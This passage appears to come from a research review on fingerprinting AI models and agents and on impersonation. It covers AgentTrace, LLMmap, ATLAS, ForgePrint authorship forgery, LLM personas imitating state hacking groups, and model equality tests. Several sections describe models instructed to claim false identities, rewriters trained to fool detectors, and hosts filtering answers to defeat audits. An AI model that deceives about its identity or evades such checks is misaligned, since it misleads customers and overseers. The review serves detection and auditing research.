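| Evidence for one label | Six runs on set tasks | One run on a benchmark task | One pull request |
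| Number of candidates | 24 | 10 | 5 |
| Right answer if the vendor changes the model | The new model | A new agent | The same product |

Their scores don't belong in one ranking because, as the last row shows, LIDAR should detect a change of model, whereas a product classifier should ideally be unaffected by it.

If a study changes the model and the harness together, its results can't show which one caused a difference in behaviour. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) makes this objection to earlier work that compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one harness with DeepSeek-V3 in another. It also applies to some of Oderinwale's agents, because each of the two DeepSeek models appears only in a harness of its own. In pull requests, the vendor's templates are a third possible cause, and a template such as Copilot's "Initial plan" commit could easily stay the same when the model changes.

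## Agents made to act like another agent or group

Copying how another agent acts, including what it does when something goes wrong, should be harder than copying a piece of its text, such as Copilot's "Initial plan" at the start of a pull request. The few experiments in this area differ greatly in how hard the impostor tried.

### Five models that claimed to be GPT-4o

*AgentTrace* (Zhao, Wu and Zhang, 2026) is designed to catch a provider that advertises one model and runs another. Its tests used GPT-4o as the advertised model and five open models as possible substitutes: two sizes each of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and a small Mistral model. Each substitute had a system instruction to claim to be GPT-4o and hide its real identity. All six models worked in the same harness, whose tools accepted only correctly formatted requests.

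The method uses deliberately awkward strings, called probes. The customer asks the agent to call a tool and copy a probe exactly into one field. The model must write the tool call in JSON, a strict text format for data. If it makes a formatting mistake, the harness returns an error message and the model tries again until it succeeds or runs out of attempts.

One probe was an identifier with an invisible character in the middle. GPT-4o usually copied it correctly. Both Llama models often added a line break that JSON doesn't allow there, which caused an error. The smaller model then tended to cut the string short, causing another error, while the larger one more often rewrote the line break in a permitted form and succeeded.

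The first mistake depends partly on how a model cuts text into tokens, which differs between model families. The two sizes of Llama 3 cut text the same way, so only their repairs can separate them. AgentTrace therefore records the first outcome, E, and each repair in order, r₁, r₂ and so on, and estimates how probable that record is for each model M:

P(record | M) = P(E | M) × P(r₁ | E, M) × P(r₂ | r₁, E, M) × …

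For each probe, the method takes the logarithm of this probability and divides it by the number of repairs, so that long series of failed retries don't dominate. It then adds up the results and picks the model with the highest total. The researchers estimated the probabilities with 50 probes and tested the method on 50 others.

| Probes used | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Right model named | 65.2% | 78.4% | 86.5% | 92.8% | 96.0% |

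Guessing among six models would be right 16.7% of the time. Using the first outcomes alone gave 66.8% accuracy, almost exactly what a method would score if it always named the right family and then guessed between the two sizes. Counting the repairs regardless of order gave 77.0%. A stylometric classifier, which compares word choice and short sequences of words, reached only 29.6%.

The scores for GPT-4o measure impersonation, while overall accuracy doesn't. AgentTrace recognised GPT-4o in 98 of its 100 trials, with an F1 of 0.99, which together imply that it mistook a substitute for GPT-4o in at most about one of 500 trials. The stylometry scores are less trustworthy because the recall and F1 listed for the six models imply more than 900 labels for 600 trials, although each trial should get only one.

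### How hard the impostors tried

Zhao and colleagues had the substitutes imitate GPT-4o only by using its name. They didn't tell the substitutes how GPT-4o repairs an error, train them on its traces or let them practise against the detector. In other versions of the instruction, the model had to produce clean JSON or explicitly deny its identity, and accuracy stayed above 94%. LIDAR's disguise tests were similarly mild.

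A better-prepared provider might pass quite easily. The researchers chose probes that GPT-4o rarely gets wrong, so an impostor mostly has to copy strings correctly. They assume that the customer's harness stays fixed, but the provider handles each reply first and could run a small program to correct the formatting. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that software that cleans up tool requests may hide some of the evidence. A target that often made distinctive mistakes would be harder to copy, because the provider would have to reproduce them at the right rate.

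AgentTrace also has no "unknown" answer, and the six models are old, so it might label an undisguised newer model as GPT-4o if that model rarely makes formatting errors.

A false name does work against a detector that relies on stated names. In *Say Shibboleth*, Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues (2026) built decoy servers that prompt an attacking agent to state its model and write short notes. When they instructed six models to give the name of another real model, the models complied in 92% of runs. Identification accuracy fell from 95% to 8% when based on the stated name, but only from 81% to 77% when based on behaviour, mainly the agents' writing. This suggests that AgentTrace's stylometry did badly for some reason other than the false name, perhaps because an agent copying strings writes little prose.

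The false names all belonged to models not enrolled in the behavioural classifier, so it could never give them as an answer. The experiment tested whether the classifier could still identify the true model, but did not test whether an impostor could make it name a chosen one. This matters because Pasquini and colleagues propose trusting a stated name if that model is enrolled and otherwise relying on behaviour. The rule raised accuracy from 8% to 79% in their test, but it would accept the false name of any impostor that claimed to be an enrolled model.

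A wrong name is also weak evidence that an agent intends to deceive. In the main evaluation, 7,854 of the 16,925 names that agents stated were not their own, and many belonged to retired models. The count is high partly because the servers rejected some names and asked again.

### Personas of known intrusion groups

An analyst investigating a break-in may want to know which organisation was responsible, and often compares the intruder's methods with those of known groups. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue, lists the techniques that each group has used. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, tested whether an AI agent can follow such a profile. (APT stands for "advanced persistent threat", a label for skilled and often state-backed intruders.)

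Claude Opus 4.6 received an instruction based on the catalogue's page for one of five groups. Three of the groups are linked to Russia, one to China and one to North Korea. The agent then faced an AI defender on an isolated test network. Each persona had four runs, two on a weakly protected network and two on a better protected one.

On the weaker network, the agents got far enough for a meaningful comparison. The share of their techniques that appeared in the assigned group's official list ranged from 55% for North Korea's Lazarus Group to 80% for Russia's APT29. Balassone and colleagues conclude that observers could plausibly mistake the personas for the real groups, and in their subtitle they write of the "collapse" of attribution based on an intruder's methods.

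These percentages don't support that conclusion by themselves. The researchers gave the agent a group's page as its instructions and scored it against the same catalogue, so some agreement was almost certain. Intruders of all kinds share many techniques, and a longer official list will match more of them by chance. Testing whether an analyst would name the assigned group would require scoring each run against the other four groups' lists too, and adding an agent with no persona. If a run as APT29 matched APT28's list equally well, the 80% would be no reason to name APT29. Balassone and colleagues also don't report a blind test in which an analyst or classifier tried to name the group.

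Their findings point more towards a different problem, that the personas are hard to tell apart from one another. All five began in the same way, and differences appeared only later, in runs that got that far. In eight of the ten runs on the weaker network, the agents also shared a conspicuous habit that none of the five official profiles contains. The researchers write that the agents' traces "bear little resemblance to their assigned profiles", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that observers would confuse them with the real groups. If every persona leaves much the same trace, an analyst can't tell which group the agent was imitating but also has no good reason to accuse that group, so the sensible answer is "unknown".

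The shared habits might even help an analyst recognise the model or harness behind the persona. The experiment can't test this, because every attack used the same model and the main runs used one harness. The results give good reason to distrust early, common techniques as evidence of who is responsible, but they don't show that attribution as a whole has collapsed, partly because the agents left out some of what sets real groups apart, such as custom malware.

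### Why partial copies gave themselves away

The best-known argument against imitation comes from research on internet censorship. Some governments block Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom, so developers built tools that disguised Tor traffic as Skype calls or ordinary web browsing. *The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) examined three such tools and found that a censor could recognise each one from a single session.

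SkypeMorph copied the packet sizes and timing of a Skype video call, but a genuine call also keeps a second connection open for control messages, and SkypeMorph had none. Adding a dummy connection wouldn't have been enough, because the two connections in a genuine call affect each other. Dropping a few packets from the call made the control connection busy, and closing the control connection ended the call. Another tool, StegoTorus, could pose as a web server, but it reported success instead of an error when asked for a page that didn't exist.

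Houmansadr and colleagues list what an imitator must reproduce: the main exchange, any side channels and the links between them, reactions to errors and poor connections, typical user behaviour, and the bugs of one particular version of the software. The censor needs to find only a few discrepancies. They add that a partial copy can be worse than none. Recognising plain Tor traffic took a fairly sophisticated analysis of many connections, whereas fake Skype traffic could be recognised from a single connection because no genuine traffic looked like it.

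Houmansadr also worked on MARK, and that team uses the same reasoning to claim that web agents will struggle to copy every layer. A website can test its visitors much as a censor can. AgentTrace does this by provoking an error and observing how the agent repairs it.

The argument is weaker for a model's habits than for Skype's behaviour. Every genuine Skype call had the control connection, so a censor could reject any apparent call that lacked it. If agent A rereads an edited file in 90% of its runs, a run without the reread is only modest evidence that the agent isn't A. A detector can reject a run for lacking a behaviour only if the harness's code always produces that behaviour, and an impostor may be able to run the same code.

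### Running or training on the real agent

Houmansadr and colleagues recommended running the real program instead of imitating it. One system they describe, FreeWave, hides its data inside real Skype calls. In *Research paper "The Parrot is Dead"*, a post to the Tor mailing list, Kadianakis (2013) agreed and suggested using a real browser and web server for traffic meant to look like browsing.

An impostor could imitate another agent by installing the same harness, such as Browser Use or Skyvern. Pasquini and colleagues could tell which of four harnesses an agent was using in 92% of runs, from traits such as how long it lets a command run, but an impostor using the same harness would show the same traits. If the impostor also rents access to the target's model, fingerprinting would correctly identify the model and harness but would not reveal that someone else is operating the agent.

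The harder case is an impostor that wants to keep its own model, perhaps because that model is cheaper or will do things the target refuses to do. The impostor could train its model on the target's runs. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 200 runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on customer-service tasks. They measured similarity by which optional tools a model uses, what it does before and after making a change, and how it reuses earlier results. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Qwen model's similarity to Claude rose from 0.59 to 0.72, while its similarity to DeepSeek R1, the control, fell from 0.64 to 0.59. The training therefore passed on some of Claude's own habits and not just general skill.

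Still, 0.72 isn't very close. In the main comparison, sixteen models from other companies scored between 0.715 and 0.827 for similarity to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without any such training by the researchers. If the two sets of scores are comparable, the deliberate copy would rank near the bottom. Kimi-K2 in its thinking mode scored highest, at 0.827, almost matching Anthropic's own Opus 4.1 at 0.830. Yang and colleagues suspect that Kimi-K2 inherited behavior from Claude but can't confirm how its developer trained it. A detector for Claude might therefore accept some ordinary models more readily than a crude imitation.

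SWE-agent-LM-32B, the coding model trained on Claude 3.7's runs, also closely resembled its teacher but was easy to identify. Neither it nor the Qwen model was trained against a detector, as a determined impostor would be. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes training against a detector, but for answers to text questions.

Training on recorded runs can also miss rare cases. A situation that comes up once in 200 runs has a 37% chance of being absent from 200 recordings. But an impostor with access to the real agent can provoke any error it expects to face and record how the agent reacts. The website's advantage is limited to tests the impostor hasn't foreseen, and that advantage may shrink each time the site uses one.

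### What a decisive test would need

A decisive experiment would name a target, A, and an imitator, B, in advance, and count how often a detector accepts B's sessions as A's. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested how a detector handles unfamiliar models by leaving one model out of enrolment, but none of the omitted models was made to imitate another.

Tests of AI agent impersonation could follow research on radio transmitters, which can be recognised individually by tiny differences in their hardware. *Replicating the Signature* (2026) reports how often an attacker passes as a chosen device under three levels of access, compared with random guessing. It also checks whether the forged signal still carries its message. At one setting of an older attack, 14.63% of the bits arrived wrong, which made the attack useless in practice.

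For agents, the levels could look like this:

| What the imitator gets | Closest experiment | What that experiment leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A's name | Zhao and colleagues | Whether B could copy A's repairs |
| A description of A's habits | Balassone and colleagues | Whether an analyst would name the target |
| Recorded runs of A to train on | Yang and colleagues | Whether a detector would accept the copy |
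| The runs and a copy of the detector | None of those above | How well a determined imitator does |

Choudhary and colleagues designed a similar five-step ladder for agents posing as people. In its last step, the agent replays real cursor recordings. The last row of the table matters most, because opponents may learn how a detector works. Kang and colleagues assume an opponent who knows that MARK uses four layers but not which features it measures.

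The researchers should set the detector's threshold before the test, for instance so that it accepts 95% of A's genuine sessions on the same tasks. Otherwise the detector could reject impostors just by rejecting nearly every session. They should also run B without asking it to imitate A, for comparison, then retrain the detector on some of the imitations and test it on new ones. Research on watermarks already reports results in this form. *Session-Bound Behavioral Watermarking for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Rahaman, Gao and colleagues, 2026) counts how many of 50 forged logs a detector accepted as the owner's.

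Each session also needs a record of whether B finished its task. *Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured both detection and task success for phone agents posing as people. It found that some simple checks fell towards chance, but the strongest learned classifier still detected the agents in live runs.

Finally, the test has to include many imitation attempts. If a detector rejects all 60 attempts in a test, its true false acceptance rate could still be about 5%. Lowering that upper limit to 1% takes about 300 attempts, all rejected. The attempts should come from several separately trained imitators, because a detector that rejects one poor imitator 300 times may still accept another.

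## Writing style and attempts to forge it

Studies of written text come closer than studies of actions to testing whether a trained imitator can pass as a specific target. In *Forging LLM Authorship Fingerprints with Targeted Rewriting*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to make one company's text look like another's. They then counted how often detectors the model had never queried attributed the rewritten text to the chosen target. Other researchers have tried to imitate human authors, with success rates ranging from zero to 78%.

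### What the classifiers measure

Stylometry identifies authors by measurable features of their writing, many of which writers barely notice. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) used 557 features, of which 403 were the frequencies of function words such as "the" and "of". The rest included letter frequencies, punctuation and parts of speech. The paper also tested a method based only on choices among synonyms. Choosing "verdant", which has many synonyms, reveals more about a writer than using a word that has none.

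Language models differ in similarly small ways. In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) had six models write product reviews, then trained a classifier to tell the models from one another and from human reviewers. Using only counts of single words and word pairs, the classifier was about 87% accurate across the seven labels. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" mattered most. "Compared" was the most useful word for recognising Grok 4.1 Fast, and "great" was the second most useful for recognising humans.

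Several contractions appear twice in the researchers' list of important features, probably because the classifier treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If so, part of what looks like style is typography, which a simple text filter could change.

Layout can matter as much as wording. In one example from Yuan and colleagues, Claude summarised a physics paper under a heading, with numbered points and bullets, while Gemini wrote three paragraphs of plain prose. Their classifiers correctly identified which of four models had written 97% of the summaries of scientific papers, but only 76% of the summaries of chat conversations, which probably allow fewer such differences.

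A classifier that relies on these cues can fail when the kind of text changes. With a fifth label for human authors, the classifiers trained on scientific papers still correctly labeled 97% of those summaries, but only 28% of chat summaries, little better than the 20% expected from guessing.

### Comparing likelihoods

An ordinary classifier learns whatever separates the sources in its training data. The alternative is to model how each source writes, then find which model gives the disputed text the highest probability. Radvand and colleagues' surprise test works this way, but it needs the candidate models' own word probabilities, which outsiders usually can't get for commercial models.

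In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) solve this problem by training a stand-in for each model family, such as GPT or Claude. Their system, ATLAS, adapts a separate copy of an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, to text from each family. Each adapted copy then assigns a probability to every token in the disputed text.

ATLAS compares these probabilities in a way that limits the effect of any one odd token. To score family A against family B, it divides each token's probability under A by its probability under B, caps the ratio at one, and averages the results. It scores B against A the same way. Suppose nine tokens are each 1.5 times as probable under A as under B, and a tenth is 1,000 times as probable under B as under A. A scores one for each of the nine tokens and almost nothing for the tenth, an average of 0.90. B scores two thirds for each of the nine and one for the tenth,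 an average of 0.70, so ATLAS picks A. Multiplying the uncapped ratios would favour B by about 26 to one. (The full method compares every pair of families and averages over several temperature settings.) Capping raised accuracy by about five percentage points on text from new model versions.

Ko and colleagues tested ATLAS on MAABench, their own collection of 228,520 machine-written texts from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Mistral and Llama families. They trained ATLAS and nine competing methods only on news, encyclopedia entries, academic writing and product reviews written by the oldest of four versions from each family. They then tested the methods on texts from the three later versions, on two new kinds of text (patents and Stack Exchange posts), or on both.

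| Test texts | ATLAS | Best other method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same versions and kinds of text as in training | 99.72% | 99.58% |
| New kinds of text | 97.97% | 95.31% |
| New model versions | 84.30% | 71.98% |
| Both new | 74.27% | 65.27% |

In ATLAS, a new model version reduced accuracy far more than a new kind of text did, which is a practical problem because vendors update their models often. When both changed, ATLAS named the wrong model family for about one text in four. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. A detector with samples of recent versions should do better, but someone would have to keep collecting them.

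The test was also closed-set, so ATLAS could only assign each text to one of five families. None of the texts came from a model imitating another model's style.

### Resemblance without imitation

Developers often train a student model on the outputs of a stronger teacher model, which is known as distillation. Ko and colleagues used ATLAS to check whether the teacher's style survives in the student's writing. They took six public models with known teachers, two each for GPT, Claude and Gemini, and had ATLAS choose each teacher's family from those three.

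ATLAS identified the correct teacher for all six students, attributing between 63% and 94% of each student's texts to that teacher. It attributed both of GPT's students to GPT, even though one was built on Qwen and the other on Llama. A developer who wants only the teacher's skills may therefore get its style as well, much as the coding model trained on Claude 3.7's runs picked up some of Claude's working habits.

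The researchers then tested ATLAS on seven recent models with no publicly established teacher. It attributed 93.8% of MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo's texts, 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's and 84.7% of GLM 5.2's to Claude. It attributed 90.6% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's texts to GPT.

A test with only three possible answers always ranks one family first, even if the resemblance is slight, so Ko and colleagues also counted the texts that the unadapted Qwen model explained better than any of the three families did. These made up at most 0.4% of the texts from each of the seven models, compared with 68% and 75% for two other models, Falcon3 and Granite 3.0. The resemblance therefore seems to be real, but its cause is uncertain. The developers may have deliberately trained on Claude's or GPT's outputs, or their training data may have included web pages written by those models. Yang and colleagues faced the same uncertainty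 when they found that an earlier Kimi model used tools much as Claude does.

It is risky to treat a stylistic match as proof of identity or deception. A detector trained to recognize Claude but not MiniMax could attribute most of MiniMax's prose to Claude even if nobody had attempted a forgery.

### Moving the label to a chosen model

Ordinary paraphrasing doesn't reliably hide which model wrote a text. Yuan and colleagues cite Mingjie Sun and colleagues, who told five chat models apart with 97.1% accuracy and found that the differences remained after simple paraphrasing, translation and summarising. Yuan's team tested rewriting aimed at a specific target.

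The summaries came from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 mini and a fast version of Grok 4. All four models summarised the same documents, so the detectors couldn't tell them apart by subject. The forger had to rewrite each model's summaries to pass as each of the other three, which made twelve pairings.

The rewriter, ForgePrint, was built in two stages. First, a larger open model used descriptions of how the two models' styles differed to produce several rewrites of each summary, and the attacker's own classifier picked the most convincing one. A model with four billion parameters was then trained on those choices to rewrite a summary in one pass. The final phase of this training prioritized factual accuracy over resemblance to the target.

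The attacker knew which models were involved and could collect labelled summaries from all of them. It never queried the four detectors that scored the results, and it had no access to their settings or training data. However, the attacker and defender collected their samples with the same prompt and model versions, which probably made the attacker's classifier a better guide to the detectors than it would be in practice.

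| Summaries of | Detector accuracy before rewriting | Label left the true source | Label moved to the chosen target |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| News | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.2% |
| Scientific papers | 96.6% | 75.6% | 47.2% |
| Chat conversations | 75.9% | 87.6% | 58.5% |
| How-to guides | 84.5% | 89.8% | 67.4% |
| Average | 85.9% | 85.7% | 60.8% |

The third column shows evasion rates and the fourth shows impersonation rates. With four labels, a rewrite that moves to another label at random reaches the target a third of the time. DIPPER, a paraphrasing program that aims at no target, had this ratio, with 61.3% evasion and 20.4% impersonation. When ForgePrint changed the label, the new label was the target 71% of the time. For the best published method for changing style, that figure was only 44%, although its evasion rate of 75.2% was not far behind ForgePrint's, so measuring evasion alone would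 have missed most of the difference between them.

In one failed attempt, ForgePrint rewrote Claude's bulleted physics summary to imitate Gemini. It replaced the heading and bullets with a single dense paragraph, which three detectors attributed to GPT and the fourth to Grok. It also garbled Claude's explanation that excited states were left out of a calculation because they decay, writing instead that they were left out "although" they decay.

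None of the four detectors resisted ForgePrint well. On news, it fooled a neural network called DeBERTa least often, 61% of the time, and a detector based on GPT-2 most often, 78% of the time. It fooled a simple word-frequency classifier 65% of the time, less often than two of the three neural networks. Much of this spread came from differences in the length of the rewrites. When the researchers cut every rewrite to the length of the original summary, the success rates against the four detectors were within 2.6 percentage points of one another, and the average fell from 70% to 59%.

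The choice of target made a bigger difference. Attempts to imitate Claude succeeded 40% of the time on average, compared with 64% to 70% for the other three. ForgePrint passed as Claude 70% of the time on news but only 5% of the time on scientific papers, probably in part because of Claude's headings and lists. The attacker had based its style descriptions only on news. ForgePrint was also limited to 256 tokens, which may be too few for one of Claude's longer summaries.

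ForgePrint is built on Gemma, Google's open model family. When the researchers added Gemma to the labels the detectors could choose from, ForgePrint's success rate on news fell from 70% to 41%. They then trained ForgePrint further on summaries written by Gemma and had it disguise those as the work of the four commercial models. It succeeded 68% of the time, even though the detectors still had the Gemma label. This test most closely resembles the fraud a customer might fear, in which a provider sells an open model's output as a commercial model's.

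### What a forgery costs

ForgePrint often damaged the content of the articles it rewrote. Yuan and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.6 Terra, check 720 news rewrites against the original articles. It judged only 37% of ForgePrint's rewrites accurate or nearly so, compared with 75% of those by the larger model from which ForgePrint had learned. Among the rewrites that passed, 71% of ForgePrint's and 53% of the larger model's received the chosen label. Multiplying the two rates shows that about 26% of all ForgePrint's rewrites both passed the check and received the chosen label, compared with about 40% of the larger model's. The larger model is therefore better at forgery when the content must stay accurate, although ForgePrint has the higher success rate on labels alone.

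Nobody checked the judge's verdicts against human judgments. The paper also gives no pass rate for the original summaries, so some of the errors may have been in them before the rewriting.

Forgery looks cheap. The researchers estimate that 1,000 news summaries cost $0.38 with Gemma and between $2.34 and $8.78 with premium commercial models. Their lowest estimate for disguising the Gemma summaries is another $0.012, but it multiplies the running time on a powerful data-centre processor by the rental price of a much weaker consumer card. Their estimate of $0.33 at data-centre prices is more believable. Neither figure includes the one-time cost of collecting data and training the rewriter. The premium prices are for large models such as Claude Opus 5, whereas ForgePrint imitated small ones such as Claude Haiku 4.5, so the experiment doesn't show that the most profitable substitution would work.

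Yuan and colleagues did not retrain their detectors on forged summaries. Retraining restored the browsing classifiers' accuracy against disguised sessions, and it might help against forged summaries too, at least until the forger trained against the new detectors.

### Imitating a person

People forged one another's writing long before language models existed. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) recounts the case of Jamie Starbuck, who murdered his wife and then emailed her family and friends in her name for almost three years. He had noticed that she often used semicolons and did the same, but forensic linguists could tell that her semicolons had a different grammatical function from his.

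Experiments on this kind of deception go back to Brennan and colleagues, who called the field adversarial stylometry and distinguished hiding one's own style from imitating someone else's. They recruited 45 people online, none of them professional writers. Each supplied about 6,500 words of earlier formal writing, wrote one passage in a disguised style, and then read 2,500 words of *The Road* and wrote another passage in the style of its author, Cormac McCarthy. The task took about an hour on average and paid up to five dollars.

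When writers disguised their style, recognition of the true author fell to roughly chance. Imitations of McCarthy passed as his work up to 67% of the time, depending on the detection method. The survey *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (2023) puts that rate at about half for two of the methods. It also reports that a later replication, *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment* (2022), found disguise slightly more effective than imitation.

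The 67% may overstate how well the participants copied McCarthy. His reference text was the only novel; everyone else had supplied essays, reports and similar writing. The imitators had to narrate their day in the third person, and any such story might have looked more like a novel than an essay. An ordinary third-person story from each participant would have shown how much of the match came from genre.

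Zeng and Nini gave GPT-4o, now an old model, samples of a private individual's emails, text messages or tweets and had it rewrite another person's text in the same style. The instructions ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model drafted several plans and versions and voted on the best. Six methods of authorship verification, which test whether the same person wrote two texts, mostly rejected the imitations, though one method, AdHominem, was often inconclusive. The elaborate instructions did not consistently work better than the simple ones.

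Some methods rejected GPT-4o's imitations more reliably than genuine texts by other people. Zeng and Nini attribute this partly to vocabulary. People reuse favourite words and phrases, but GPT-4o varied its wording more than the people it imitated. An imitation can therefore fail because it looks like a model's writing, even if it has picked up some of the target's habits.

Newer models did little better with similar help. Gupta and Ishihara gave each of their six models three reviews by one Amazon customer, about 2,100 words in all, and asked for a review of a different kind of product. An imitation succeeded if it was close enough to those reviews to count as the same person's work, by a threshold set on human reviews. The success rate was 32.5% for Gemini 3 Pro, 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast, and zero for GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2.

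Gemini's lead came largely from copying. Its reviews contained about 700 sentences taken word for word from the samples under each set of instructions, even the one that forbade copying. The same comparison between the customers' own reviews found 58. The researchers had also picked the 100 most consistent writers from a pool of 2,144. Consistent writers proved easier to imitate, so success rates would probably be lower for typical customers. The 87% accuracy in telling the models apart came from these same reviews, so most models remained recognisable while trying to write like someone else.

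Gupta and Ishihara contrast Zeng and Nini's findings with those of *Masks and Mimicry* (Alperin, Leekha and colleagues, 2025), which reports a success rate of up to 78% for imitating an author of fan fiction. That study used open models but gave them more help. One method retrieved samples of the target's writing and analyzed their style before rewriting anything, and others involved extra training. The highest success rate for hiding an author's identity was 92%.

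Alperin and colleagues attacked a single verifier, which judged passages of roughly 250 words. They counted an imitation as successful if it changed a correct verdict of "different authors" to "same author". They treated any score of 0.29 or more as a match, a threshold they chose to balance false matches against missed ones. An investigator who wanted to avoid false accusations would set the threshold higher, and fewer imitations would pass.

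### Access and effort

Much of the disagreement between these studies probably comes from how much the imitator had to work with.

| Study | Imitator and target | Help for the imitator | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and Nini | GPT-4o as private individuals | Writing samples and instructions | Mostly rejected |
| Gupta and Ishihara | Six models as Amazon customers | About 2,100 words and instructions | 0–2.5%, or 32.5% with heavy copying |
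| Brennan and colleagues | Untrained people as a famous novelist | 2,500 words, in a task of about an hour | Up to 67% |
| Alperin and colleagues | Open models as fan-fiction authors and celebrities | Retrieved samples or extra training | Up to 78% |
| Yuan and colleagues | A trained rewriter as four commercial models | Many labelled samples and a practice classifier | 61% on average |

The detectors, thresholds and kinds of text also differ, so we can't tell from the table how much effort alone contributes. The experiment with Gemma's summaries is better evidence because it tested every method against the same detectors. With a written instruction, the detectors attributed the summaries to the chosen model 15% of the time. Style descriptions, examples and a practice classifier raised this to 35%, and training raised it to 68%. Zeng and Nini left training out of their study because it takes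 more data and resources than a casual impostor is likely to have, so their result doesn't conflict with ForgePrint's.

A model's style is probably easier to forge than a person's. A forger can buy as much of a model's writing as it needs, on the subjects it needs, whereas a private person may have left only a few thousand words. Models may also write more consistently than people when their instructions stay the same, and Gupta and Ishihara found that consistency helps the imitator.

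Coding agents could be especially exposed to forgery, since their public pull requests supply plenty of writing samples and *AgenTag* identified them mainly by their prose. None of the five studies tried to forge an agent's pull requests. A rewriter that changed only the descriptions and commit messages would leave the tool calls and file edits unchanged, but a project maintainer usually has no record of those.

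## Test questions put to a model service, and models tuned to pass them

Customers often reach a model through a reseller or hosting company instead of its developer. OpenRouter, for example, passes each request to one of several hosts, and the customer sees little more than the model's name and its answers. A host can save money by running a smaller model than the one it sells, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's weights (its learned numbers) less precisely. Customers can test for a substitution by asking questions that different models answer differently, but the host can retrain the cheaper model to pass such tests, as well as rewrite its answers.

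### Eight chosen questions

In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) present a method that identifies the model behind a chatbot from its answers to eight questions. They built it for security testers, who want to know which attacks a model is vulnerable to, but customers can use it too.

A good test question gets different answers from different models, but similar answers from the same model whatever instructions its host has given it. The researchers wrote roughly 50 candidate questions and searched for a set that worked well together. Some are about who made the model or when its training data end. Even false answers help tell models apart. Phi-3-mini identified itself as GPT-4, while the larger Phi-3-medium models correctly identified themselves as Phi. Other questions mix languages or request something harmful, since models word their refusals differently.

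LLMmap turns each question and its answer into a list of numbers, and a small neural network identifies the model from the lists for all eight questions. The researchers trained it on 42 models, all now old, with varied instructions and settings, then tested it with instructions and settings not used in training. It identified the right model 95% of the time, and 90% with only three questions.

A second version lets the user enrol a new model without retraining the network. This version was right 91% of the time for models in its training data and 81% for models enrolled afterwards. With an extra classifier, it was about 82% accurate at detecting whether a model was enrolled.

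A host that knows the questions can interfere with the test. In one experiment, the host replaced any answer that refused a request or named a model or its maker, and LLMmap's accuracy fell by more than half. Switching to other kinds of question restored accuracy to about its earlier level. Ordinary requests, such as rewriting a sentence, also worked, though LLMmap needed more of them.

Retraining may be harder to overcome. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace modified models to the models they came from, and the top match was correct for only 5 of 22. Tracing a modified model is harder than recognising an unmodified one, but the result shows that a modified model's answers can differ greatly from its parent's.

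### Comparing two sets of answers

A customer with access to a trusted copy of the advertised model doesn't need to name the model behind the service. It is enough to test whether the two give the same answers equally often. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with a two-sample test. They send the same prompts to both, several times each, and measure how similar two answers are by counting the positions where they have the same token. The test then calculates

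D = S(copy, copy) + S(service, service) − 2 × S(copy, service)

where S is the average similarity between answers to the same prompt. If the service runs the advertised model, D should be close to zero. To judge whether D is too large to be chance, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and see how often D comes out as large.

With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected altered versions of a model, including quantized and watermarked ones, a median of 77% of the time, at a false-alarm rate of 5%. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, it always detected a swap between unrelated models, and detected swaps between some Llama models about 75% of the time. Briefly training a Llama model on computer code changed even its continuations of Wikipedia passages enough for the test to detect the difference more than half the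 time.

In the summer of 2024, the test flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit. One company's version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The test can't explain the difference, which could come from a substitute model, quantization or faulty software.

Some other tests need more than answers. *DiFR* (2025) describes one that compares each answer from the service with a set of answers, typically 100, from a copy of the model on the customer's own machine. The test also needs the probabilities that the copy assigns to words.

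### One-word answers

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) shows that much shorter answers can identify a model, because models are bad at choosing at random. When asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The full set has ten such requests, such as for a colour, a city or a coin flip, each in four languages. Bruckner put these 40 probes to 165 models, usually 30 times each, for $34.44 in total.

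A customer checks a service by comparing how often it gives each answer with how often the genuine model does, and accepts the service if the frequencies are close enough. Bruckner set the threshold so that genuine models failed as often as other models passed. Both error rates were then 7.3% with all 40 probes, or about 600 short questions, and 10.6% with eight probes, or about 120. Even at 7.3%, if only one service in a hundred were cheating, about 89% of the services that failed would be honest.

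The "other models" in this test were mostly unrelated to the genuine one, and none was imitating it. A smaller substitute from the same family might be harder to detect. Honest services also differ from one another. In 10 of 34 comparisons between two hosts of supposedly the same model, their answers differed as much as those of some pairs of different models.

Parikh (2026), in *Forty Questions*, gets more out of fewer answers by asking things like "Name a smell" or "Name a poet" and using the unusual replies. Suppose model A said "petrichor" in five of its eight reference answers, model B never did, and 19 different answers to the question are on record. Parikh's formula for the probability of an answer is

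(times the model gave it + 0.1) / (number of reference answers + 0.1 × (different answers on record + 1))

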